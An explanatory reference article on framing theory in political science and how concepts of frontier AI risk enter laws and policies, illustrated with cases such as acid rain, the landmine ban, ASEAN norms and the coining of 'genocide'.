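# How policy frames for frontier AI risk are adopted, changed or absorbed into existing concepts

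## What a policy frame is, and how to tell whether it has been adopted

The same worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) appears in official texts under different names: "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act, "catastrophic risk" in Californian law, and "security" in the title of a British government institute. The name affects who is responsible and what the law requires them to do.

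Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legal definitions differ, and the models that count as frontier change whenever a developer releases a stronger one. Researchers in universities, non-profit institutes and AI companies coin many of the concepts for what such models might do, and campaigners take these concepts to newspapers and parliaments. The companies also adopt some of them in their own policies and lobby over the wording of laws. The legislators, regulators and security agencies who receive the concepts already have working vocabularies. For example, a financial regulator thinks of failures that spread from bank to bank, and an intelligence service thinks of hostile states. Along with a term, the proposers offer these institutions a description of a situation that includes a culprit and a course of action. Social scientists call such a description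 a frame.

### Frames

The idea of a frame comes from the study of conversation. Oliver and Johnston's *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research* traces it to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who in the 1950s used "frame" for the signals by which people show each other how to take their words and actions. The sociologist Erving Goffman built a theory on it in *Frame Analysis* (1974). Goffman's frames are "schemata of interpretation", mental patterns that let a person locate, perceive, identify and label an event. For example, when someone's eye quickly closes and opens, an onlooker sees a blink if they apply a physical frame and a wink if they apply a social one.

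Entman (1993), in *Framing*, made this something a reader can look for in a text. On his account, people who frame a situation select some parts of it and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Framing can serve four functions: defining a problem, naming its cause, passing a moral judgement and recommending a remedy. One sentence may perform several of these functions, many perform none, and a text need not include all four. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news about foreign affairs. Journalists who used it identified certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

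An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts, illustrates how a change of description can affect people's choices. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. The experimenters then described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22 per cent chose the certain option. Because the facts were identical in both versions, the difference can be attributed to the wording, but this also limits the result's bearing on policy. Officials who call a danger "systemic"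 are usually picking out different facts from officials who call it a threat to national security.

Suppose, for example, that an AI model can help a person with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Here are three possible frames for that capability.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | A product can injure the public | The developer tested it too little | The developer was negligent | Tests before release; liability for harm |
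| National security | A hostile group gains a weapon | Terrorists and foreign states seek the capability | The hostile group is to blame | Secret testing; limits on access and exports |
| Existential risk | Humanity could lose its future | Developers race to build stronger systems | Nobody may gamble with everyone's lives | Slow or stop development |

Under the national security frame, the developer is a possible partner of the state, whereas under the existential risk frame its ordinary business is the source of the danger. A government that accepts either description has partly chosen which department will handle the matter.

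Donald Schön and Martin Rein brought frames into the study of public policy, most fully in their book *Frame Reflection* (1994). They argued that some policy disputes go on for decades, however much evidence the parties collect, because the parties hold different frames, and a frame influences what its holder will accept as relevant evidence. Planners who saw a slum as "blight" wanted to clear the whole area, while others who saw a living community wanted to repair it, and more facts about the housing would not have settled the dispute. Schön and Rein also separated rhetorical frames, which people use to persuade others, from action frames, which an observer infers from laws, programmes and routines. The two can differ within one government, as when a minister speaks of human extinction while the department funds work on fraud and data protection.

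People can frame a danger without making it up. *Does discourse matter?* (Feindt and Oels, 2005) describes environmental problems as socially constructed because, although the floods and illnesses are real, people dispute what kind of problem they represent. Expert tools also matter, since toxic substances became a political issue only after scientists had the techniques to detect them and study their effects on health.

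### Words, arguments and ideologies

One term often stands for a whole frame. Entman gives the example of "affirmative action", which he takes from the sociologist William Gamson. Once such a term is in general use, a speaker who chooses another risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. But people can also hear a term without understanding its frame. Oliver and Johnston discuss "institutional racism", which makes sense only to people with some background knowledge. Others may take it to mean personal prejudice, and they then have a different cause in mind and probably a different remedy.

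An argument is narrower than a frame. It gives reasons for a conclusion, and people who share a frame can still argue fiercely. Entman describes such a debate in the United States before the Gulf War, when politicians and journalists disagreed about whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first, with war likely later. The political elite tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Under the conventions of journalism, that view was not newsworthy, so few people heard it and politicians felt no pressure to adopt it. Similarly, two AI companies could disagree about whether safety tests should last three weeks or three months while agreeing that testing is the remedy.

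An ideology is broader than a frame. Oliver and Johnston define it as a system of meaning that joins a theory of how society works to values, and to norms about promoting or resisting change. They complain that many researchers of social movements use "frame" as a synonym for ideology and so lose the means to describe what activists do in public. In their main example, abortion in the United States, the strongest opponents in the 1960s drew on Catholic doctrine about sex, procreation and killing. Physicians wanted to be the judges of medical necessity, and feminists held that women must control their own bodies. Yet both sides came to use the language of civil rights, with opponents of abortion applying it to the fetus and supporters of abortion rights applying it to the woman. A researcher who treats "frame" and "ideology" as synonyms cannot say that people with opposed ideologies used the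 same frame.

Oliver and Johnston also object to accounts that reduce persuasion to marketing, in which activists repackage a message to fit what the audience already believes (a fit known in the literature as "resonance"). Repackaging can win support on a particular issue, they argue, but people acquire an ideology through education, repeated contact and time. Similarly, in AI policy, a senator who writes "catastrophic risk" into a bill has accepted a description of a problem, but may not share the wider beliefs of the researchers who proposed it, for instance that AI could end human history or that the interests of distant generations weigh heavily today. The frame is also a more useful unit than ideology for studying laws and company policies, because these texts state problems and remedies but seldom set out a theory of society.

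### Hajer's two tests, and acid rain

Maarten Hajer, a Dutch political scientist, writes of discourses rather than frames. He defines a discourse as a set of ideas, concepts and categories with which people make sense of the world, together with the practices that reproduce it. He considers a discourse dominant only if it passes two tests. *Impending doom or unnecessary panic?*, a study of polluted mine water in South Africa, sets them out. A discourse passes the first, structuration, when it starts to dominate how a ministry, a firm or a society thinks about a subject, so that people must use its terms to be taken seriously. It passes the second, institutionalisation, when it becomes established in institutional arrangements, so that organisations act on it.

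Hajer developed these ideas by studying acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, largely from burning coal and oil, react with moisture in the air. The damage often occurs in a different country from the one that produced the pollution. *Acid rain in Great Britain* (Hajer, 1995) starts from Britain's reputation as "the dirty man of Europe", which it earned because its government stubbornly denied that its coal-fired power stations did harm abroad. Most analysts explained the denial by interests and power. They thought the government was trying to delay action and using scientific uncertainty as an excuse.

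In *The Politics of Environmental Discourse*, Hajer compared Britain with the Netherlands and looked at language and routine as well as interests. In the 1980s a new way of talking about the environment was gaining ground, which he called ecological modernisation. It held that normal politics can solve environmental problems and that preventing pollution pays, so nobody has to lose. *Catastrophe as a matter of choice*, Anna Bramwell's 1996 review of the book in Times Higher Education, notes that when governments began to publish national environmental plans around 1990, the British and the Dutch both put a photograph of Earth on the cover. A reader judging by the covers alone would have concluded that both countries had adopted the new thinking to the same extent.

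The review's evidence suggests that Britain adopted the language of the new discourse before the practice. It reports that the state bodies responsible for acid rain policy were slow with pollution statistics, nobody monitored the whole country consistently, no participant dealt with the health of trees, and officials made decisions piecemeal. The Dutch abandoned this style of policymaking in the late 1980s and turned to critical loads, the amounts of pollution that a forest or lake can take without significant harm. They started from the goal of healthy trees and set targets that would achieve it. In the Netherlands, the new discourse had passed both of Hajer's tests.

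Bramwell also notes that Hajer does not really say whether the Dutch targets had begun to work. The tests measure the success of a discourse, which can be complete even if trees keep dying. Likewise, a frame for AI risk could shape every statute in the field without making anyone safer.

Hajer (2020), in *Acid Rain*, calls acid rain an emblem, an issue through which people understood environmental trouble in general, and argues that the controversy was also a renegotiation of the rules of environmental policy-making. After about 1986, global warming replaced acid rain as the problem regarded as worst, for reasons that Bramwell finds unclear. A concept may therefore drop out of official texts because attention has moved elsewhere, without anyone having refuted it.

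Hajer's tests are hard to apply, and *Impending doom or unnecessary panic?* notes that he gave no clear guidance on how to use his concepts. The paper examines the dispute over acid water that began to flow from abandoned gold mines near Johannesburg in August 2002, including who was to blame, how bad it was and how fast the government should act. Reconstructing the competing accounts took 19 interviews and a search of documents spanning sixteen years. That much work suits a study of one controversy in one country, but comparing many AI documents from several jurisdictions requires a cruder test.

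### Outcomes and levels of uptake

The two measures below were created for this reference and are not established scales. One classifies what happened to a concept when it reached a document.

| Outcome | The proposers' term | The proposers' concern |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Survives | Survives with its original meaning |
| Redefinition | Survives | Changes in meaning, or in the demand that goes with it |
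| Absorption | Gives way to a concept that policymakers already used | Survives, at least in part, under that older concept |
| No uptake | Absent | Absent |

Environmental politics has clear examples of absorption. Feindt and Oels mention climate change being treated as a security issue, scarce resources as geopolitics, and environmental policy as a matter of economic competitiveness. They also note that frames commonly fail to be adopted because the relevant public does not respond or other problems seem more pressing. Misreading "institutional racism" as personal prejudice is an accidental redefinition. Lawmakers often redefine terms on purpose and for good reason, since a court can apply a number of deaths but not "a threat to humanity's future".

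The border between adoption and redefinition is the hardest to draw, because it depends on what the proposers meant, and they may disagree among themselves. Entman's four functions help to distinguish the two. If a text keeps the proposers' account of the problem and its cause but replaces their demand for a halt to development with a duty to publish a report, the outcome is redefinition, even if the terms are the same.

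The other yardstick ranks how far a concept got.

1. **Speech.** A minister or chief executive uses the concept in a speech, an interview or a press release. Nobody has to do anything as a result.
2. **Preamble.** The concept appears among the stated reasons for a law or declaration. EU drafters call these passages recitals. Judges may consult them to interpret a law, but they create no duty by themselves.
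3. **Legal definition.** The text fixes what the concept covers, for example by a number of casualties or by the computing power that a developer used to train a model. This settles whom the later duties can reach.
4. **Operative provision.** The text requires someone to do something, such as test a model or report an accident.
5. **Penalty.** An authority can fine or otherwise punish those who fail to do it.

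The same levels of adoption roughly apply to company policies. A company can define a threshold of dangerous capability and promise not to release a model that crosses it. The threshold corresponds to a definition, and the promise to an operative provision. The company normally faces no penalty for breaking the promise unless a law or contract makes it binding.

Schön and Rein's rhetorical frames belong near the bottom of the ladder and their action frames near the top. The levels are ranked, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. The step from preamble to definition may change little, while the step from duty to penalty may change how a whole industry behaves. Reaching the top level does not guarantee an effect, since an authority may never use its power to fine.

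A concept's outcome and its level can vary independently. Campaigners may see their own term adopted, with its meaning intact, in a speech that creates no obligations. They may also see their concern absorbed into an older concept that is enforced through inspections and fines. Which they should prefer depends on whether they want to change how people think about AI or how companies act next year.

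### Limits of the method

Two groups' use of the same term does not prove that one influenced the other. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it affected the audience's thinking. It also does not show where the writers got the frame. Legislators who write "systemic risk" may have taken the phrase from AI researchers, or from financial regulation, where it means a risk that failure spreads through a whole system. Telling which requires successive drafts, dates, and testimony from the drafters. Testimony can be unreliable, because lobbyists have reason to claim credit.

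Word counts can also mislead. Entman criticises coders who add up positive and negative statements as though all were equally important. Researchers who score policy documents for the risks they mention face the same problem, because a concept that appears once, in the definition on which every later duty depends, can matter more than one mentioned forty times in a preamble.

A concern can exist without the word now used for it. The British Academy's *Lessons from the History of UK Environmental Policy* (2022) points out that environmental policy has a long history, although "the environment" became a category of public concern only recently. Victorian campaigners fought over a plan for a reservoir at Thirlmere, in the Lake District, and a historian who searched their papers only for today's vocabulary could easily miss the dispute. A missing term is even harder to interpret in security agencies'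 published documents, because much of what they write about AI is secret.

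## Why new ideas tend to arrive in existing concepts

Many scholars of politics think that a new concern has its best chance of reaching law when its advocates express it in concepts that their audience already uses. If they are right, absorption and redefinition are the ordinary results of a successful campaign, and a new term that keeps its full original meaning is the exception. The claim comes in pieces from several literatures. Put together, it is an argument in six steps:

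1. People who propose a new concept can rarely make laws themselves, so they have to persuade officials, legislators or voters.
2. These people judge a proposal by concepts and values they already hold, and they must justify their decisions to others who hold them too.
3. A society's stock of concepts and values changes slowly, usually over a longer time than a campaign lasts.
4. Therefore proposers who attach their concern to an accepted concept ask less of their audience, and succeed more often, than proposers who ask it to learn a new one.
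5. An accepted concept brings with it familiar remedies, and institutions that know how to apply them.
6. Therefore new ideas tend to reach law inside existing concepts, and tend to change on the way.

Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are premises. The argument is about a tendency, so one successful new term would not refute it. It would be seriously weakened if new terms generally did as well as old ones, or if events and money explained the outcomes and the choice of words made no difference.

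### The innovating ideologist

In an early version of this explanation, the historian Quentin Skinner argues that people who want to do something their society distrusts, and need it to look legitimate, have to describe it in terms of approval that the society already uses. He calls such people innovating ideologists. *Moral principles and social change* (Skinner, 2012) makes this argument against Lewis Namier, who dismissed politicians' principles as excuses made up after the fact and concluded that they cause nothing and that historians can leave them out of their explanations. Skinner grants that a politician may be insincere but denies that Namier's conclusion follows, since even an insincere politician may need to make an action look legitimate.

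Skinner's main example is the merchants of early modern England. Many of their contemporaries suspected that trade for profit was a form of greed, so merchants and their defenders described commerce in the language of Protestant devotion. They called foresight with money "providence", and said that a man who kept careful accounts attended to his business "religiously". A merchant who claimed to be pious and conscientious then had reason to avoid conduct that those words could not plausibly cover, whether or not he believed in them. Edling and Mörkenstam (1995), in *Quentin Skinner*, quote Skinner's description of the difficulty as partly one of "tailoring his projects in order to fit the available normative language". The last step of the argument rests on this mechanism, since people change their projects to fit the words they borrow.

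Skinner's political example is Lord Bolingbroke, who led the opposition to Robert Walpole's ministry in the early eighteenth century. Namier's followers dismissed Bolingbroke's ideas as self-interested "flapdoodle" and, as The New York Review of Books recounts, never asked why he chose those ideas in particular. He attacked Walpole for corruption and for keeping a standing army because the political theory of the day held that absolute rulers used both to crush popular liberties. His audience already feared losing those liberties, and he could only accuse Walpole of bringing that loss about.

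The audience's concepts can change too. Christianity Today's *The Most Satisfying Trade* (2010) reviews Mark Valeri's history of merchants in Puritan New England. The colony's first ministers worried that self-interested traders would exploit their neighbours. By the 1720s their successors spoke comfortably in the language of the market, and many people believed that God had written the laws of commerce. Valeri attributes the change to shifts in theology and religious culture. It took about a century, which supports the premise that such change is slow. It also means that a concept with no chance of acceptance in one generation may seem obvious to a later one.

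Skinner later revised his account in a way that complicates the study of uptake. In his early 1970s work on the innovating ideologist, he assumed that every term of praise or blame has a standard meaning at a given time, which the innovator covertly manipulates. In *Rhetoric and Conceptual Change* (1999), Skinner gives up this assumption after reading the Roman teachers of rhetoric. Quintilian advised an advocate who could not deny the facts to restate them in kinder words, so that extravagance became generosity and negligence became simplicity of mind. The technique works because many vices closely resemble virtues. The advocate claims that this particular act was generous, not that "extravagance" and "generosity" mean the same thing. On this later view, no neutral authority can say which description is correct, and anyone who tries to lay down the proper use of such a word is taking a side.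 The distinction between adoption and redefinition therefore reflects the proposers' point of view, and legislators may reasonably reply that the proposers never had the authority to fix the word's meaning.

### Tool kits, inherited symbols and recombined ideas

In *Culture in Action* (1986), the sociologist Ann Swidler offers a reason why people keep to concepts they know. She compares culture to a tool kit of symbols, stories, habits and skills from which people put together ways of acting. She argues that people tend to pursue the ends for which they already have the tools, whereas earlier sociologists had mostly thought that culture shapes conduct by giving people ends to pursue. By the same reasoning, an agency that has spent decades licensing medicines will tend to see a new danger as something to license. But Swidler makes an exception for unsettled times, such as revolutions and religious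 revivals, when people learn new ways of acting from explicit doctrines. The preference for existing concepts should therefore be strongest in settled periods.

The political scientist Sidney Tarrow describes a dilemma for activists in *Power in Movement* (1994). Inherited symbols are familiar, but many support the order the movement wants to change. Invented symbols can express opposition but may not move the public. Tarrow thinks organisers combine the two during their conflicts with authority. For example, the strikers who occupied the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk in August 1980 demanded an independent trade union, which no government in the Soviet bloc then allowed, and hung a familiar symbol, a portrait of the Pope, on the shipyard gate.

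Martin Carstensen applies similar reasoning to the people who receive the ideas. In *Paradigm Man vs. the Bricoleur* (2011), he describes the policymaker as a bricoleur, the French word for a handyman who makes do with whatever is in the workshop. Faced with a new problem, such a policymaker combines elements of several existing ideas into something that works and can win support. Carstensen rejects the picture of policymakers who think within one doctrine until it fails and then convert to another. On this view, an official may use a campaigner's description of a danger and add a remedy from elsewhere, without having to decide whether the campaigner's view of the world is true.

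### Frame alignment

In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986) give the most detailed account of how activists fit a message to an audience. They define "frame alignment" as linking an organisation's view of a situation to the views of people who might join it, and argue that nobody takes part in a movement without some such link. They distinguish four ways to make the link, and Benford and Snow (2000) gather later studies of these in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*.

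Bridging connects compatible frames that nobody has yet joined. In the late 1980s, for example, West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Amplification strengthens a value that the audience already holds. White separatists, for example, whose beliefs most people found repugnant, talked of love, pride and preserving heritage.

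In frame extension, an organisation takes up issues outside its original cause because potential supporters care about them. A history of the American Federation of Labor from 1881 to 1955 found that market and political institutions seemed to compel the federation to extend its frame. Leaders cannot always control extension. In the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886, ordinary members stretched the frame in directions their leaders disliked.

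Transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. In an example Skinner borrows from the philosopher Ian Hacking, one generation may see behavior as child abuse that the previous generation saw as wholesome discipline, even though the way parents behave has not changed.

Bridging, amplification and extension leave most of the audience's beliefs in place, while transformation requires people to give some up. An AI researcher who tells banking regulators that failures could spread between AI systems as they spread between banks is bridging. A researcher who tells them that an ordinary product launch puts humanity's survival at risk is attempting transformation, and will probably find it harder to persuade them. Benford and Snow suspect that bridging is among the most common of the four, but note that few scholars have studied it systematically.

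Snow and colleagues set out to explain why individuals join movements, and their theory may explain much less about why ministers make laws, even if alignment is necessary for both. A person can join a march because its message appeals to them, but a minister also needs legal powers, a budget and a majority.

### Resonance and master frames

According to Benford and Snow, whether an aligned frame resonates depends on its credibility and salience. A frame is credible if its promoters act consistently with it, the audience can see apparent evidence for it in the world, and the speakers have standing. American peace groups in the 1980s put a retired admiral on their platforms to gain that standing. A frame is salient if it concerns beliefs that are central to people's lives, matches their everyday experience and fits the stories their culture tells.

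The Chinese students who occupied Tiananmen Square in 1989 did well on several of these counts. They could point to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union as evidence that a communist state could change. They expected the government to call them counter-revolutionaries, so they asked for reform and drew on traditional Chinese stories of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community. Onlookers saw that the students lived by their stated principles, and contrasted this with how officials behaved. The students' frame resonated with the public, and many ordinary citizens joined them, but it did not persuade the leaders who had the power to decide, and the government sent in the army.

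People who warn of human extinction are at a disadvantage because nobody has lived through the danger they describe. Its severity does not automatically make up for this. In the American campaign for nuclear disarmament, the more activists stressed how grave and urgent the threat was, the less they felt that anything they did could help. They got around this by appealing to duty. The movement agreed that nuclear war was the problem but disagreed bitterly about its cause, with some groups blaming runaway technology and others the arms industry, capitalism, moral decline, or one or both of the superpowers.

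A few frames are so broad that one movement after another adopts them. Snow and Benford call these master frames. Oliver and Johnston trace the best-known example, the rights frame, from the civil rights movement in the American South to other ethnic movements and the women's movement, and then to campaigns for gay people, students, animals and fetuses. A master frame has to accommodate the demands of new movements. In Chile, the left's frame of the 1950s and 1960s dealt only with the working class and had no place for feminism, but the call for a "return to democracy" in the 1980s was broad enough for feminists to add their own demands.

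### Landmines and the taboo on indiscriminate weapons

The political scientist Richard Price studied a campaign that got most of what it wanted this way. Armies had laid anti-personnel landmines as ordinary weapons through much of the twentieth century, and a 1980 treaty protocol restricted them without banning them. Six non-governmental organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In December 1997, 122 states signed a convention in Ottawa that forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer these mines.

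In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Price calls the campaigners' central technique grafting, which means attaching a new norm to an established one. The campaigners based their case against mines on the old principle that soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians. They argued that mines cannot make this distinction because they explode whether a soldier or a child steps on them, and may do so decades after the war has ended. They also compared mines with chemical weapons, which most governments already regarded as illegitimate. This was redescription in Skinner's sense, because the campaigners asked governments to agree that a familiar weapon belonged in a category they already condemned, rather than to accept a new value.

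The classification also shifted the burden of proof from critics of mines, who had previously had to show that a ban was practicable, to defence ministries, which now had to show that they needed the mines. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study by a retired army officer that questioned how useful mines had been in past wars.

The concern about mines entered law by being absorbed into the concept of indiscriminate weapons. The demand for a ban survived, so absorption need not weaken a demand. Much depends on the remedy already associated with the older concept. The taboo on chemical weapons came with prohibition, whereas a concern absorbed into consumer protection is more likely to lead to a warning label.

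The United States, Russia and China stayed outside the convention even though it fit the old principle. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia, although they still believed that soldiers should spare civilians.

### One norm accepted and another rejected in Southeast Asia

Landmines are only one case, and a successful one. Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, compared two outside norms that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) within a few years of each other, with different results. By 1990, ASEAN had firm habits. Its members did not interfere in each other's internal affairs, and they dealt with disputes by consulting informally until everyone could agree.

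The first norm, common security, came from Europe. It holds that rival states become safer by cooperating than by arming against each other. Soviet, Canadian and Australian politicians suggested an Asian counterpart to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a standing forum that also dealt with human rights. ASEAN governments disliked the idea because it might have put outsiders in charge and opened their domestic conduct to criticism. Officials and think tanks in the region reworked it, keeping the regular talks among all the powers, including rivals, but leaving out the formal institutions and human rights. The ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994, with ASEAN as its host.

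Under the second norm, a state's sovereignty should not shield everything it does at home. In 1998 the Thai foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed "flexible engagement", which would let ASEAN members openly discuss each other's domestic affairs when these affected their neighbours. Two recent events gave him a strong case, as ASEAN had admitted Myanmar under military rule and a financial crisis had spread from Thailand across the region. Only the Philippines clearly supported him. The other ministers settled for a vaguer formula, "enhanced interaction".

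Acharya explains the difference by whether local actors could adapt each norm to non-interference. They could trim common security until it was compatible, but flexible engagement was an exception to non-interference, so trimming it to fit would have left almost nothing. The reworked security norm also improved ASEAN's image, because ASEAN now presided over meetings of the great powers, whereas the open criticism involved in flexible engagement was likely to bring only quarrels among its members. Acharya calls the successful process localisation. He stresses that insiders with standing in the region carried it out, which distinguishes his account from those in which foreign campaigners teach norms to a receptive audience. His framework is also useful for studying what governments outside Europe and North America do with imported AI concepts.

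Governments' interests could also explain both outcomes. A forum for talks required little of its members, while flexible engagement exposed every government in the region to embarrassment. The two norms differed both in how well they fit existing concepts and in the burden they placed on governments, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

### The risk of circular explanation

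A similar doubt applies to much of the research on resonance. Often the only evidence that a frame resonated is that people joined the movement or the law passed, so it is circular to explain that success by resonance. To avoid this, researchers would have to establish what the audience believed before the outcome was known, and also study frames that fitted those beliefs but failed.

Few have done so. Benford and Snow describe most of their propositions about resonance as hypothetical, and they single out a study of the Czech Republic as one of the few that examine a failure. Feminists found little support there in the 1990s. The communist state had imposed paid work on women without relieving them of housework, so many associated the goal of equality with exhaustion. The women's experience under communism came before the feminist campaign and researchers can document it separately, so the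 explanation is not circular. More than two decades after Goffman's book, Benford (1997), one of the founders of the approach, thought it was time for systematic empirical studies of framing.

Valocchi's history of the American civil rights movement's internal battles, as reported by Benford and Snow, finds that the integrationist rights frame prevailed over its competitors because of funding and elite support, not because it resonated best. The outcome depended on who controlled important sources of funding, which organisation political elites favoured and which ones they repressed. This is a serious problem for the argument from resonance, since the rights frame is its main example. The frame may have spread to later movements because it was familiar, but it had become familiar partly because of money and political power.

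### "Genocide"

New words are sometimes adopted, though few campaigners have taken one of their own from a book to a treaty as quickly as Raphael Lemkin did with "genocide". Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, coined the word in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). The UN General Assembly declared genocide a crime under international law in 1946, and in December 1948 it adopted a convention that obliges states to prevent and punish genocide.

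Lemkin had tried existing words first. In 1933 he proposed two new international crimes to a conference on criminal law in Madrid. He called the destruction of national, religious and racial groups "barbarity", and the destruction of their works of art and culture "vandalism". The conference did not take up his proposal. On a simple reading, this contradicts the argument, because the existing words failed and a new one, "genocide", succeeded.

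However, the two attempts differed in more than vocabulary. In the years between them, about six million Jews were murdered, the state responsible was defeated, and the victors searched for legal terms in which to judge it. The word was also less new than it looked. Lemkin built it from the Greek *genos*, a people or tribe, and the Latin ending found in "homicide", so an educated reader could guess its meaning and see at once that it named a crime. The General Assembly's 1946 resolution made the analogy with homicide explicit by comparing the denial of a group's right to exist with the denial of an individual's right to live. Criminal courts, treaties between states and the protection of minorities all existed already. "Genocide" fits Benford and Snow's account of framing well, in which a frame is usually new because of how its makers combine familiar elements.

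The treaty also changed Lemkin's concept, which had included the destruction of a group's language, religion and culture. The negotiators removed most of this, as well as political groups, which the 1946 resolution had mentioned. The convention requires an intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. The term survived with a narrower meaning, so the outcome counts as redefinition. Enforcement took much longer than drafting, and an international court first convicted someone of genocide in 1998.

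The case suggests a weaker version of the argument, in which a new label can succeed if its parts are familiar and an event has left people without an adequate word. Skinner's work also allows for this. He notes that English speakers in the early seventeenth century acquired new terms of praise for frugal, punctual and conscientious people, and he treats such vocabularies as reflections of deeper changes in social life. On that account, new words follow new conduct, so a term coined for a danger that has yet to appear may be less likely to catch on.

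### What a resonant frame can cost

Even if existing concepts improve a campaign's chances, campaigners should not necessarily use them. In *Resonance and Radicalism* (2003), Myra Marx Ferree compared feminist arguments about abortion in the United States and Germany. She found that each country's legal and political institutions favoured some arguments over others, and that feminists who used the favoured ones had to give up part of their demand.

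In the United States the favoured language was individual choice and privacy, on which the Supreme Court had based the right to abortion in 1973. But a right to be left alone by the state does not entitle anyone to its help, and in 1980 the court held that the government need not pay for abortions for women who could not afford them. In Germany the favoured language was protection, because the constitutional court had ruled in 1975 that the state must protect the life of the fetus. German reformers made headway by arguing that women in distress needed help more than punishment. After another ruling in 1993, most early abortions remained formally unlawful but went unpunished if the woman had attended counselling. Women could obtain abortions, but the law did not recognise the self-determination that feminists had demanded.

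Ferree argues that people may deliberately choose a radical frame that does not resonate, knowing the disadvantages. They may hope to change what the audience finds acceptable in the long run, as New England's ministers changed their minds about trade. A movement can also divide the work. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States split into abolitionists, who wanted to end it, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time. Benford and Snow report that the factions disagreed about methods and aims, but each recognised that it needed the other.

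### Policy windows

John Kingdon's theory of how issues reach the government's agenda puts much less weight on wording. Over four years in the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and he published the results in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He distinguished three largely independent processes. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. Specialists develop proposals, many of which wait for years. Political conditions change with elections, shifts in the national mood and pressure from organised interests. A major change becomes likely when a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment come together in what Kingdon calls a policy window, which soon closes. Advocates whom he calls policy entrepreneurs keep their proposals ready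 and attach them to whatever problem is getting attention at the time.

The principle that soldiers must spare civilians cannot explain why landmines were banned in 1997, because the principle was just as available in 1960 and mines were just as indiscriminate then. By 1997, however, the cold war had ended, and aid workers and deminers were reporting heavy casualties in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, had also invited other governments to sign a treaty by the end of the following year. The ban's fit with the existing principle may have determined its form once these conditions were in place.

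Kingdon's theory and the argument about existing concepts overlap more than this contrast suggests. Kingdon found that a proposal survives among specialists only if they think it is technically feasible and affordable and it fits their values. The last condition is close to resonance. He also thought that most new proposals recombine old elements. As political concerns changed, advocates of public transport in American cities presented much the same plans first as a cure for traffic congestion, then as a cure for air pollution, and later as a way to save energy. Kingdon's theory also has a circularity problem, because observers often recognise a policy window only after a proposal has succeeded.

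### Gaps, overlaps and misalignments

Philosophers of technology ask what is wrong when existing concepts no longer seem adequate. Hopster (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, distinguishes three situations. In a conceptual gap, people lack a concept for describing or judging a new technology. In an overlap, more than one existing concept could apply and it is unclear which suits best. In a misalignment, an existing concept seems to apply without difficulty, but using it does not express the values its users would want to express if they thought about it.

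An artificial womb would create a conceptual gap, because "giving birth" seems the wrong term for removing a baby from a device after forty weeks, an event that involves one living being instead of two. Social robots create an overlap, because people perceive them as in some sense alive while knowing that they are not. They could also lead to conceptual misalignment. The concept of a being owed moral consideration extends quite naturally to a humanlike robot, but some critics, including the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, warn that extending it would disrupt government and the economy.

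The other theories miss that officials respond differently to gaps, overlaps and misalignments. Officials who perceive a gap have a reason to accept a new term, while those who perceive an overlap will argue about which department is responsible. For example, an AI model that can help an amateur make a pathogen falls under both product safety and national security. A misalignment provokes no argument because the existing concept appears to work, so absorption can hide it for years. A law that measures catastrophe by deaths and damage would cover human extinction but give no separate weight to the loss of all later generations, which some proposers care about most.

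Hopster concedes that observers may classify the same case differently, so that one sees a missing concept where another sees two in conflict. The choice is partly strategic. People who want a new institution have reason to claim that there is a gap, and existing agencies have reason to deny it. Concepts can also stretch to new uses without any disruption, as "security" did in "cybersecurity" and "privacy" in "genetic privacy". (Psychologists study a related widening of concepts of harm under the name concept creep, and securitisation theorists study how speakers get an issue accepted as a security threat.)

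### Predictions for a new AI risk concept

The theories make the same prediction about a concept that fits existing values, suits a capable agency and appears just after an accident. They disagree about mixed cases, such as a poorly fitting concept that enters law after a shock or a familiar one that officials ignore for years. A wholly new vocabulary after a shock would support Swidler's exception for unsettled times, while a response using powers officials already had would better fit Carstensen's handyman account.

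| Theory | Condition for uptake | Prediction for a new AI risk concept |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating ideologist | Terms of approval or blame that the audience already uses | Proposers borrow such terms, and then adjust their demands to match them |
| Tool kit | Skills and routines that institutions already have | Each agency sees the danger as the kind it knows how to handle, except in times of upheaval |
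| Recombination | Elements that policymakers can combine and defend | Officials keep part of the concept and add a remedy from elsewhere |
| Frame alignment | Credibility and salience with the audience | Concepts tied to visible harms and trusted speakers do better than distant or abstract ones |
| Grafting and localisation | An existing norm that the concept can extend, and respected insiders to rework it | The concept enters in altered form, and fails if it contradicts a norm that insiders value |
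| Costly resonance | Agreement with favoured legal and political language | The version that succeeds leaves out the most radical demand |
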